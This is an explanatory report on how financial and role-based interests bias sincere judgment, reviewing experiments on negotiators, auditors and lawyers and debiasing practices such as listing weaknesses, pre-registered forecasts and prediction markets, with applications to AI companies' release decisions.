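# Organizational practices against interest-driven belief: how they are run, how well they work, and their use in AI labs

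## How an organization's interests shape sincere beliefs, and what a remedy must change

Organizations often base decisions on estimates that nobody can check at the time, such as what a project will cost, whether a product is safe, or when it will be ready. The people who make these estimates usually stand to gain or lose by the answer. An interest-driven belief is a sincerely held belief that has moved toward what benefits the person or organization holding it. For example, a team whose budget depends on a project comes to believe that the project is sound. Psychologists have studied this tendency since at least the 1950s, and organizations have developed practices to correct it. They ask for written forecasts before the result is known, compare a plan with the record of similar plans, assign a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, ask a red team to find how a plan could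 fail, bring in independent advisers, and protect staff who disagree. Companies that develop advanced AI now use some of these practices because the company that profits from selling a system also judges whether it is safe to sell.

Two other kinds of wrong estimate look the same on paper as one that comes from interest-driven belief. The first is strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly giving a false estimate to get a plan approved. A manager who does this keeps the true figure private and could produce it on demand, whereas a manager with an interest-driven belief has only the figure given to the board. The second is ordinary error, which comes from missing information or bad luck. It makes some estimates too high and others too low, so over many decisions the errors roughly cancel, while interest-driven errors lean the same way and add up.

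A single forecast about an unknown quantity is not enough to tell whether the forecaster is biased, so experimenters give the same evidence to people with opposite interests. Spamann (2020) explains the reasoning in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. An event has only one true probability, so if people randomly assigned to opposite sides make systematically different predictions, at least one side must be wrong, and the assignment explains the difference. The method cannot show how much of the error comes from each side, and it's possible that only one side is biased.

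### How the belief forms

Interests shape beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour the conclusion a person wants. They can take each step in good faith.

Interests begin to shape beliefs when people search for reasons. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), reviewing the research in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, note that people tend to look for reasons on one side of a question and to stop looking early. In pay negotiations, for example, each party has to choose which other employers make a fair comparison. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study that surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania about which districts they regarded as comparable. The study found a self-serving bias in the two sides' views of fairness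 and an effect of that bias on strikes. But negotiators may give strategic answers to such a survey, as Autor (2006) points out in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, so it cannot establish that their views are sincere without supporting evidence from experiments.

Interests can also produce uneven standards of proof. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, describe two ways the same fact can count differently for different people. First, they may perceive it differently. When Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a film of the same rough football game between their universities, the Princeton students saw Dartmouth commit more than twice as many infractions as their own team, while the Dartmouth students saw roughly equal numbers. Second, people may agree on the fact but disagree about its importance. In another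 study, subjects considered two workers, one of whom had received $25 for seven hours, and named a fair wage for the other's ten hours. They named $35.24 on average when the ten hours were their own and $30.29 when they were somebody else's.

People then remember the remaining information selectively. In an experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein found that negotiators remembered more of the information that favoured their position, and that those whose recall was more lopsided also had a more lopsided idea of a fair outcome.

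Colleagues with the same stake can push the belief further. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Many advisers endorsed their client's valuation. Of the revisions the others proposed, 56 to 70 percent, depending on how the experimenters paid the advisers, were toward a more extreme figure, and only 10 to 27 percent were toward a more moderate one. A company department is much larger than an adviser and a client, but its members share a stake in the same way when all their budgets depend on the same project.

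Interests can shape sincere beliefs only where there is ambiguity, because people can forget inconvenient arguments only when there is more than one argument to remember. Thompson and Loewenstein call complexity an enabling condition for this reason, and they found that giving negotiators more background on a dispute widened the gap between their ideas of fairness. Giving a divided management team more information may therefore divide it further.

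Even small differences of this kind can be expensive. In another of their experiments, 21 pairs of business students negotiated a wage. Before starting, each student wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. Students on the union side wrote $10.61 on average, and those on the management side wrote $10.46. Under the rules of the exercise, those 15 cents were worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Strikes lasted about seven days on average, and a seven-day strike cost the union nearly $600,000 and management over $1.4 million. The size of a pair's bias strongly predicted the length of its strike.

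### One accident file, two predictions

The best-known demonstration uses a real lawsuit from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sues the driver of a car for $100,000 after a collision. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran it with 98 business students in pairs, randomly assigning one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of facts, testimony and witness reports, and knew that the other had the same pages. Each then wrote down a guess of how much a judge had awarded based on the same materials. The pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to settle, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

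In the 26 control pairs, the plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, about 70 percent of the award. (The remaining pairs first listed the weaknesses of their own case, a remedy the experimenters were testing.) Across all the pairs, the gap averaged $41,800 among those that failed to settle, compared with $6,562 among those that settled. Thirty-five percent of the control pairs failed to settle.

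Students were rewarded for accurate predictions, which gave them a reason to write what they expected even if they were otherwise bluffing. In the 1995 version of the experiment, as Autor describes it, a student earned an extra dollar if the prediction fell within $5,000 of the actual award. The experimenters converted $10,000 of case money into one dollar, so the bonus was worth as much as moving the settlement by $10,000. The 1997 version offered money or points toward a course grade. A plaintiff who privately expected $30,000 but wrote $50,000 would have expected to lose the reward. The predictions still lay far apart, which suggests that most students believed what they wrote. Because every student could earn the reward, the experiment doesn't show how much wider the gap would have been without it.

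A dollar is a small reward, but Stark and Milyavsky cite a later experiment in which the bias remained when students playing prosecutor or defence counsel in a criminal case could earn 100 euros for predicting the court's ruling. They also cite a study of some 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants did worse at trial than under a settlement offer they had refused. The lawyers' years of experience made no difference to the error rate. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable gambles that went wrong, so the figures are an upper limit on the harm from biased belief. Still, they make it hard to argue that the bias disappears when real money is at stake.

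The bias seems to enter while people read. In the 1995 version, some students learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached fewer settlements. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this comparison in a computer laboratory and found an effect in the same direction, but so much smaller that their Bayesian analysis put most of the weight on the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because the self-serving weighing of legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. Other experiments on self-serving belief have replicated less well. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) reran a 2015 study with a larger sample and a somewhat different design and did not reproduce the main findings;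 if anything, beliefs leaned the other way. Interest-driven belief is real in the lawsuit setting, but its size varies considerably with the circumstances, so the $21,783 figure is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

### Auditors and advisers

Students who play litigants for half an hour may behave differently from professionals with a code of ethics, so Moore and colleagues gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms. The problems were chosen because they had no clear answer under the accounting rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 percent. The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. However,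 the manipulation was only a line of text, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Nobody paid the auditors for accuracy, so we cannot tell whether they believed their answers or were only playing a role. The volunteers who advised on the sale of the fictional company also gave private judgments. After giving their public advice, they wrote a report that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. They earned $3 extra if their figure was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company. Sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that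 their role had influenced them but had little idea how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. In a further experiment, 57 percent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 percent were.

Moore and colleagues concede that the advisers' desire to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients could instead explain the results. They reply that working professionals face the same pressure, and that people tend to bring their private beliefs into line with their public statements anyway.

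More surprisingly, the advisers' private valuations did not differ significantly according to whether they earned a flat fee, a share of the client's gains, or the prospect of future business. With fewer than twenty advisers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but a bias clearly appeared among advisers who had nothing to gain from it. Spamann found something similar among 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of those he assigned to the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, against fewer than a fifth of those he assigned to the respondent. In most classes, the students made these predictions within 40 minutes of learning their side. He doubts that motive is the right explanation, since the bias outlasts the role and any reward that came with it. People may instead be making a coherent story out of the arguments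 they have rehearsed. Cutting the financial tie may therefore not be enough for an organization, because a salaried analyst with no bonus is still working for one side.

### What a remedy has to change

A person who sincerely believes a convenient estimate has usually neglected some of the evidence, so a new argument, or an old one they have never had to consider properly, may change their estimate. If they are misrepresenting the estimate, they already know the argument, and hearing it again only helps them prepare a reply. A check on the figures by someone else, or a penalty for false ones, is what changes their behaviour.

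The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the United States. Moore and colleagues object that this assumes auditors know when they are biased. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not know. Punishment is also remote and uncertain, whereas auditors deal with the client directly. Other accounting researchers reply that the threat of lawsuits balances the temptation. The experiments cannot settle that dispute, because no participant faced any punishment. Urging people to be impartial also does little. Spamann reminded half of his later students that he now wanted the opinion of a neutral observer, and the reminder had no detectable effect.

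The 2010 paper concludes that eliminating partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest. This goes further than its data, because the experiments tested instructions and small payments but no procedure that forces people to deal with the opposing evidence.

Real organizations have both problems at once. An engineer gives an honest but hopeful completion date, and a manager who knows the date is too early moves it up another month before the board meets. Researchers who study cost overruns on large projects still disagree about how much of the overrun comes from optimism and how much from deceit. An organization that cannot tell which problem it has needs practices that make people consider evidence they have neglected and also produce figures that someone else can check.

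AI companies have several interests that can bias their judgment. Their revenue depends on releasing models, and a rival may release first and take their customers. Many employees hold equity, so a delay can cost them money. The evidence on whether a model is safe is also ambiguous, which makes motivated reasoning easier. None of the experiments above involved AI developers, so we can only infer that the results apply to them, though it would be surprising if a bias that affects auditors and law students did not affect AI developers too.

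A practice against interest-driven belief can have an effect at three levels:

- **Discussion.** People raise objections or facts that they would otherwise have left out. Minutes and transcripts can show this.
- **Judgment.** Somebody's estimate or confidence moves. Showing it takes a record from before and after, or a comparison group.
- **Decision.** The organization makes a different choice, or sets a different date, budget or condition, that would not have come about without the practice. This is a decision change.

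In the accident experiment, the predicted award is a judgment and the settlement is a decision. A practice can affect discussion without changing judgments, or change judgments without changing decisions. A committee can spend an hour on an objection and keep its estimate. It can also lower its confidence in a launch from 90 to 70 percent and still launch on schedule, because 70 percent was enough. Effects on decisions are the hardest to prove, since a company that postpones a product after a review might have postponed it anyway. The best evidence comes from choosing at random which decisions get reviewed, but companies almost never do this with major decisions. The next best is a dated record of what the company intended before the review, compared with what it did afterwards. Participants' reports that they found the exercise useful are at most evidence about the discussion.

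Organizations can also adopt a practice on paper while making decisions as before, which is called decoupling. For example, a company may hold a review only after it has announced the launch date, or send the report to people who have no power to act on it. Executives can do this without cynicism. If they sincerely believe that a product is safe, they will see the review as a formality and schedule it accordingly, so the belief that the practice should correct can also make the practice ineffective. Decoupling is easy to miss in the review itself, which may still include sharp questions and produce a long report. It shows in the record of decisions, if after many reviews nobody can name a date, a budget or a condition that one of them changed.

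## Reducing self-serving judgment in the people who decide

Before an organization brings in critics or outside reviewers, the people who decide can take several precautions themselves. They can judge the evidence before they learn or dwell on what is at stake, list the weaknesses of their own case, prepare to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know, and then write the judgment down. These steps take little time or money. Researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, often on students, so it is unclear how well the steps work together.

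All of these practices are harder for a decision-maker who already knows the stakes, such as the head of an AI company who owns shares in it.

### Judging the evidence before the stakes

Babcock and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments with the accident file, students who learned which side they were on only after reading the case showed no self-serving bias in their predictions, perhaps because an opinion is harder to change once it has formed. The laboratory replication found that the order mattered much less, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

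*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it matters when advisers learn about a financial incentive. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. All of them knew about the commission when they gave their advice, but some learned about it before evaluating the investments and others only afterwards. Those who learned early recommended the commissioned investment more often. An adviser who has already concluded that the other investment is better must give advice they know to be bad to earn the commission, whereas one who knows about the commission from the start can come to believe in the product. Telling advisers about the commission only after they have evaluated the investments therefore protects against interest-driven belief, but it doesn't stop an adviser who is willing to mislead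 the client knowingly.

Stakes other than money can also bias judgment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organizers assign each debater a side at random. The debaters were experienced at arguing for positions they had not chosen, and they learned their side only shortly before the debate. Even so, their beliefs about relevant facts shifted toward their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

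The debates are closer to an executive's situation than most laboratory tasks. A chief executive who has spent a month telling investors and customers that a model is ready may come to believe it just from arguing for it. Hearing the opposing side for an hour in a review meeting would probably not undo that belief. Here too, it can help if the executive judges the safety evidence before starting to promote the release. Spamann's law students argued first and made their predictions afterwards. He suggests that a neutral first look at the case might have given them more neutral, and perhaps lasting, expectations, but he did not test this.

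A lab leader cannot use this remedy in full, because the people who read the accident file without bias did not know which side they were on, and a leader already does. In one weaker version, staff could remove the names from the test results of the new model and several older ones, then ask the leader which look safe enough to release. In another, the leader could write down a view of the safety results before opening the revenue forecast or the launch calendar. Either way, the leader would still have a general interest in releasing products, and these experiments did not test whether hiding only part of the stake helps.

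It may be more effective to give the first reading to someone with a different role. In Spamann's mock court, 40 percent of the students who played the judge predicted that the petitioner would win, a share between those of the two groups of advocates. These students had read the same materials and heard the same arguments as the advocates, but had no side to defend.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

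The strongest evidence for any of these steps comes from *Creating Convergence*, the experiment in which business students negotiated over the motorcycle accident. After the students had learned their roles and read the file, the experimenters gave 23 of the 49 pairs an extra instruction. It explained that people in a dispute often fail to think carefully about the weaknesses of their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, because plaintiffs tend to get less than they expected and defendants tend to pay more. It ended with the request "please list the weaknesses in your own case." The lists stayed private, so nobody could lose a bargaining advantage by being honest. The other 26 pairs, the control group, went straight to their predictions.

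The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 among the pairs who listed weaknesses, compared with $21,783 in the control group. Of the 23 pairs who listed weaknesses, 22 settled (96 percent), compared with 65 percent of the control pairs. Their average legal costs were about half as high, at $13,478 compared with $27,308. Listing weaknesses privately therefore changed both judgments and decisions, which few practices against interest-driven belief have done in a randomized experiment.

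With only 23 pairs, however, the estimate of the remaining gap is imprecise. The published standard error is consistent with both no gap and a gap of about $16,000. The article reports whether the two sides' predictions came closer to each other, but not whether they came closer to the judge's actual award. In a company where everyone has the same interest, there is no opposing prediction to converge with, so listing weaknesses would help only if it made the estimate more accurate.

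In an earlier version of the experiment, Babcock and colleagues told students about the bias without using the list. The warning had no effect on the size of the bias or on settlement. Students who received it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune. Stark and Milyavsky cite other research with the same result, including a study in which telling people to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially did not reduce their bias.

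According to Stark and Milyavsky, who obtained the original materials, the students who listed weaknesses had also received a warning. At the start of the instruction, in a paragraph that the published article omits, these students read that plaintiffs' answers are typically $20,000 higher than defendants' and that pairs with a large difference are much less likely to settle. The warning alone had failed earlier, so the list probably made the difference, but the two may work better together than the list alone.

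#### Whether the effect held

Stark and Milyavsky had 468 law students at twelve American law schools read the same case online and act as lawyers for one of the parties. They gave about half of the students a similar instruction, leaving out one sentence that they considered too suggestive. They also raised all the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation, which brought the judge's award to $45,840.

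One of the researchers' two questions was what the judge would award. The plaintiff's lawyers predicted $8,172 more than the defendant's lawyers without the instruction and $3,065 less with it. The effect went in the same direction as in the original experiment, but there was much less bias to remove. The control group's gap was only marginally significant and came to 18 percent of the award, compared with about 70 percent in *Creating Convergence*. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between the two groups' gaps also falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers excluded seven students who had received the instruction but listed no weaknesses, which could make the effect look slightly stronger than it would be in practice.

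The students also said what settlement they themselves would consider fair, whatever the judge might award. The instruction made almost no difference to the gap in these answers, which was $16,351 without it and $15,684 with it. The students who listed weaknesses mostly took the task seriously, and many wrote down several sensible ones, but they seem to have used them only to predict the judge's award. Stark and Milyavsky suggest instead asking people to describe how the dispute looks to the other side, which has reduced self-serving views of fairness in other studies. But this may also backfire. In one of the studies they cite, Epley and colleagues (2006) found that people in competitive settings who considered the others' perspective gave less self-serving answers about what was fair, but then took more for themselves.

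This difference affects how a release decision should be worded. Whether a model's risks are acceptable is closer to the question about fairness, because no later event will prove the answer wrong. But a lab leader who estimates how likely outside testers are to get around the model's safeguards within a month is making a prediction. If the results carry over, listing weaknesses will make leaders more willing to correct their predictions than their views of what is acceptable, so they should make the list before answering questions that have a factual answer.

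The most discouraging result comes from *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), a study of 481 lawyers in 44 American states who each had a case due for trial within a year. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of achieving it. Before the estimate, the researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to give reasons why they might fail. The other 269 gave reasons afterwards or not at all.

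The average estimate was 64.3 percent in both groups. The lawyers actually reached their goal in about 57 percent of cases, so they were overconfident by about seven points, and giving reasons did not reduce this. With these sample sizes, the study could have missed a reduction of three or four points but probably not a larger one. The overconfidence was concentrated among lawyers who thought they would probably win. Those with estimates above 60 percent averaged about 76 percent whether or not they had given reasons first. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest.

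The difference from *Creating Convergence* could have several explanations. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues think people who are more deeply invested in a real case may resist the remedy more. The lawyers may also have already known the weaknesses after months of work, so that the list told them nothing new. And their reasons were often thin. Eighteen lawyers in the group refused to give any. Among the lawyers in the study who did give reasons, 42 percent stopped after the first. That first reason was usually the facts of the case or an unpredictable judge or jury. It was the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved only 3 percent of the time.

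A lab leader with equity is more like these lawyers than like a business student who first read the case half an hour ago. The list is still worth making because it takes so little effort, but a company shouldn't rely on it to correct the leader's confidence. The company could at least prevent superficial answers by requiring several reasons, including one about its own work, such as a test that the safety team ran too late or a safeguard that only its designers have tried to break. Someone should also compare the leader's estimates before and after making the list. If the estimate doesn't change in any of a dozen decisions, the exercise has probably become a formality.

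Spamann mentions a more demanding alternative by Schweizer (2018), who asked people to estimate separately the probabilities that go into a calculation and then showed them what those probabilities implied. This eliminated the bias among participants who were not lawyers. A leader deciding on a release might estimate how likely the model is to have a dangerous ability, how likely the company's tests are to find it, and how often the tests raise a false alarm. If the estimates are 20 percent, 70 percent and zero, and the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.06 divided by 0.86, or about 7 percent. A leader who had felt almost certain that the model was safe would have to reject one of the estimates or accept the result. People can still skew each estimate in their own favour, but they have to do it in several places, where others can see it.

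### Answering to an audience whose view is unknown

Companies often try to improve decisions by making somebody accountable for them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. People who know their audience's view tend to move toward it. People who learn that they must explain a decision only after committing to it tend to look for justifications. Accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion and do not know the audience's view. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how people reached the decision rather than only how it turned out.

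The timing of accountability matters because it affects how people read evidence. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who did not expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to explain it. Those who knew in advance did not make this mistake. A review meeting that a company schedules after its executives have made up their minds comes too late to prevent it.

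Few audiences in a company meet these conditions. A lab leader usually knows that the investors want a release and that the head of safety would like more time, and can prepare an answer for either. A lab can keep the audience's view unknown by choosing the questioner by lot from a group of people with different opinions, and announcing the name only after the leader has submitted a written judgment. The leader should know from the start that somebody will ask how each important piece of evidence affected the conclusion. Most of the research behind this advice used students with little to gain from their answers, so it is less certain that the advice works against a large financial interest. The review also found that accountability can leave some errors unchanged or make them worse. For example, people who expect to explain themselves may give weight to irrelevant details because they are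 trying to use all the information they have.

Time pressure may counteract these practices by making people more biased toward their own side. Stark and Milyavsky had their law students complete a questionnaire on the need for closure, which is a preference for having any answer over remaining uncertain. Students who scored higher were more biased toward their own side, although the instruction to list weaknesses seemed to work about as well on them as on the others. Earlier research they cite found that time pressure and mental fatigue raise the need for closure and that accountability lowers it. Stark and Milyavsky measured the need for closure as a trait and did not put anybody under pressure. It is therefore only an inference that an executive deciding late at night before a launch would be more biased than the same executive a week earlier, but making the decision earlier has little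 downside.

### Recording the judgment

The last step is to write the judgment down, because people misremember their earlier standards in ways that suit them. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues telephoned the lawyers after their cases had ended and asked whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was. About 66 percent said they had, but when the researchers compared the outcomes with the original goals, the figure was 57 percent. Going by the lawyers' own reports, they had been slightly underconfident. Of the 208 who had missed their goal, two thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the result.

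A lawyer who remembers the goal as lower than it was has no reason to estimate more cautiously next time, which may partly explain why experience did not help. A lab leader could make the same mistake by wrongly remembering that the company had always expected a few serious incidents after release. The record should therefore include the estimate, what would count as a bad result, the list of weaknesses and the date. The leader should write it before the discussion with colleagues begins, because otherwise it will show what the group agreed on rather than what the leader believed.

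### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing a financial interest is probably the most common remedy for a conflict of interest, and it is easy for a lab leader who can't sell shares. Disclosure is supposed to let people who receive advice discount it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers with a conflict gave even higher figures when they had to disclose it than when it stayed secret. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than if they had not been told about the conflict.

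The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel that people who have been warned are responsible for protecting themselves. The same three researchers found the pattern again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But disclosure can help when advisers are able to refuse a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down.

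A lab leader who already holds equity no longer has that choice, except over new grants of shares. Telling the board about the shares gives its members information they may need, but they can't tell how far to adjust the leader's estimate of a model's risk. Disclosure also doesn't change the estimate itself, and the leader may feel freer to argue for release after disclosing the interest. Disclosure is more useful when it leads to action, such as requiring people with large holdings to leave the final judgment to others.

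### Training people to recognize bias

The best evidence that courses on bias can work better than warnings is *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), though warnings have failed so often that there is good reason to doubt that courses do better. In the study, 290 graduate students in professional programmes received a single session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. As part of their normal courses, they also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told that it was connected to the training. Because of scheduling, some did the case before the training and some after it. Those already trained were less likely to choose the option that corresponded to launching, and their written answers suggested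 that they had looked less one-sidedly for support.

This is more impressive than a result from a test at the end of a course, because the students had to make a choice and had no reminder to be careful. The training also gave them practice, whereas a warning only gives people information, which they tend to apply to everyone but themselves. But the schedule determined who trained first, which is weaker than deliberate random assignment, and the case was still an exercise.

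The students also had nothing to gain from the launch option, so the study shows only that training can reduce one-sided searching in people who have no stake in the answer. Spamann's law students had spent a year or more learning to argue both sides of a question, and most had no personal interest in the case, yet they still favoured the side he had given them. Training is reasonable for the staff who prepare the evidence for a release, but it is a poor reason to trust the judgment of an executive who will profit from that release.

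## Writing down forecasts and stopping conditions in advance

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues could tell that lawyers had misremembered their goals only because the researchers had recorded those goals before the trials. Organizations can do something similar through pre-registration, which means recording and dating a forecast, a test or a decision rule before anyone knows the result. A forecast, such as a 10 percent chance of a serious incident within three months, can be compared with what happens later, so it is fairly easy to hold people to it. A stopping condition states which result would make the organization delay or cancel a plan. It is harder to enforce because the people it constrains can often change it.

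### The procedure

1. Phrase a question that somebody can settle. For a release, the question could be whether the company will log a serious incident, as its incident policy defines the term on the day of release. Name the person who will settle the question, preferably someone outside the release team.
2. Set a date for the answer. Without one, a forecaster whose prediction has failed can always say that it hasn't come true yet.
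3. Collect a probability from each person privately, before any discussion. Keep the individual figures as well as the average, since an average of 10 percent can hide one engineer who wrote 60.
4. Store the answers where the forecasters cannot edit them, for example with the board's secretary. People may add a revised forecast with a new date, but the old one stays.
5. State which result would change the decision, and how. A company might decide that if the median forecast of a serious incident is above 20 percent, it will first release the model to a small group of customers. If no answer would change anything, the exercise can still teach people about their own accuracy, but it won't affect this decision.
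6. Score the forecasts when the date arrives.

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean of the squared gaps between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

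Suppose a team gives each of ten releases a 10 percent chance of a serious incident, and three of them have one. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1 for each of the seven quiet releases and 0.9 for each of the other three. Squared, these gaps are 0.01 and 0.81. The ten squares add up to 2.5, so the team's score, which is their average, is 0.25. A colleague who had forecast 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. Someone who knew nothing about the releases and forecast 50 percent every time would also have scored 0.25.

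It is easy to choose 30 percent in hindsight, but a forecaster would have needed a basis for it beforehand, such as the record of earlier releases. Ten releases are also a small sample. If the true risk had been 10 percent each time, three or more incidents would still have occurred by chance about 7 percent of the time, so one poor score is weak evidence of bias.

The score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. A forecaster who assigns a catastrophe zero probability gets a perfect score of 0 until one happens. An AI company would learn more by asking forecasters about more common events that might precede a disaster, such as outside testers getting around a safeguard within a month.

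### What happened when scientists had to commit in advance

Scientists also have an interest in favourable results, and medical trials allow a comparison of results before and after pre-registration. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. The investigators in the later group had all registered their trials before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where they had to declare the main outcome. None of the earlier investigators had done so.

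A heart trial measures many outcomes, and an investigator who has not named the main one in advance can pick whichever makes the treatment look best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the investigators had been free to present those benefits as the main result, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

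They also checked some rival explanations. Investigators compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. However, registration began for all the trials at once, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000, such as better ordinary care for patients in the control group. Eighteen of the later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so their investigators must have registered them after the work had begun, though possibly before they saw the results.

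Psychologists have a stricter version called a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Selective reporting very likely explains some of the difference but probably not all of it, because researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt.

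A lab that runs forty safety tests on a model can choose which results count after seeing them, as the heart researchers could before 2000. It can reduce that freedom by naming, before testing starts, the few results that will count toward the release decision. Unlike the scientists, though, a company has no outside registry to keep its declarations and no journal that has committed, by accepting a registered report, to publish an unwelcome result.

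### Prediction markets inside companies

Several companies have collected employees' forecasts through internal prediction markets. Employees, usually trading with play money, buy and sell shares that pay out if a certain event happens. If a share that pays one dollar costs 30 cents, the traders as a group give the event about a 30 percent chance.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed the markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, an American producer of basic materials. Ford already employed an expert to forecast weekly sales. For the six vehicle lines studied, the mean squared error (the Brier calculation applied to quantities) of the market's forecasts was about 25 percent lower than the expert's. With only 78 forecasts, the difference was just short of statistical significance. The improvement was about as large at Google and between 8 and 9 percent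 at Koch, and both were statistically significant. But the experts at those two companies were only helping to write the market questions and may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

Employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, mainly about the company's deadlines. In markets on whether a project would finish on time, shares in the favourable outcome were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points, after allowing for other pricing errors. The overpricing was smaller and not statistically significant in markets on user numbers or product quality. Traders were somewhat too pessimistic about events outside the company.

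Project members and their friends tended to bet on success. This could have been strategic misrepresentation, because Google showed the prices on its intranet home page and a high price made a team look good. Other evidence suggests sincere optimism. After a 2 percent rise in Google's share price, prices for favourable outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, but the effect disappeared almost at once. New employees were also especially optimistic. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that both strategy and sincere overconfidence probably contributed.

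The optimism at Google faded over the two and a half years of data. More experienced traders bet against it and made money, while unsuccessful ones tended to stop trading. In the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) single out Google for its optimism, but the earlier paper had also found optimism at Ford, where traders overrated new car features. A company that asks only the project team for forecasts would lose the correction that came from people outside the team, who knew enough to judge a deadline and had less reason to believe it would be met.

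#### Whether managers acted on the prices

There is little evidence that the forecasts changed decisions, and most of it is anecdotal. A Google executive told a company-wide meeting that management had failed for six quarters to fill a senior position, and that employees had bet heavily that it would not succeed. Management then looked into the problem, changed its plans for the new team and the type of candidate it wanted, and filled the position that quarter. Ford said in a press release that it had decided against an in-car vacuum and a bicycle carrier because of trading in its prediction market. The markets appear to have changed decisions in both cases, but the only source for each is the company itself. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to choose at random which Google objectives got a market, but there were too few objectives to detect an effect of plausible size.

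They also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have already known about the problems, worried that the prices would count as inside information, or preferred that nobody measure the project before it was finished.

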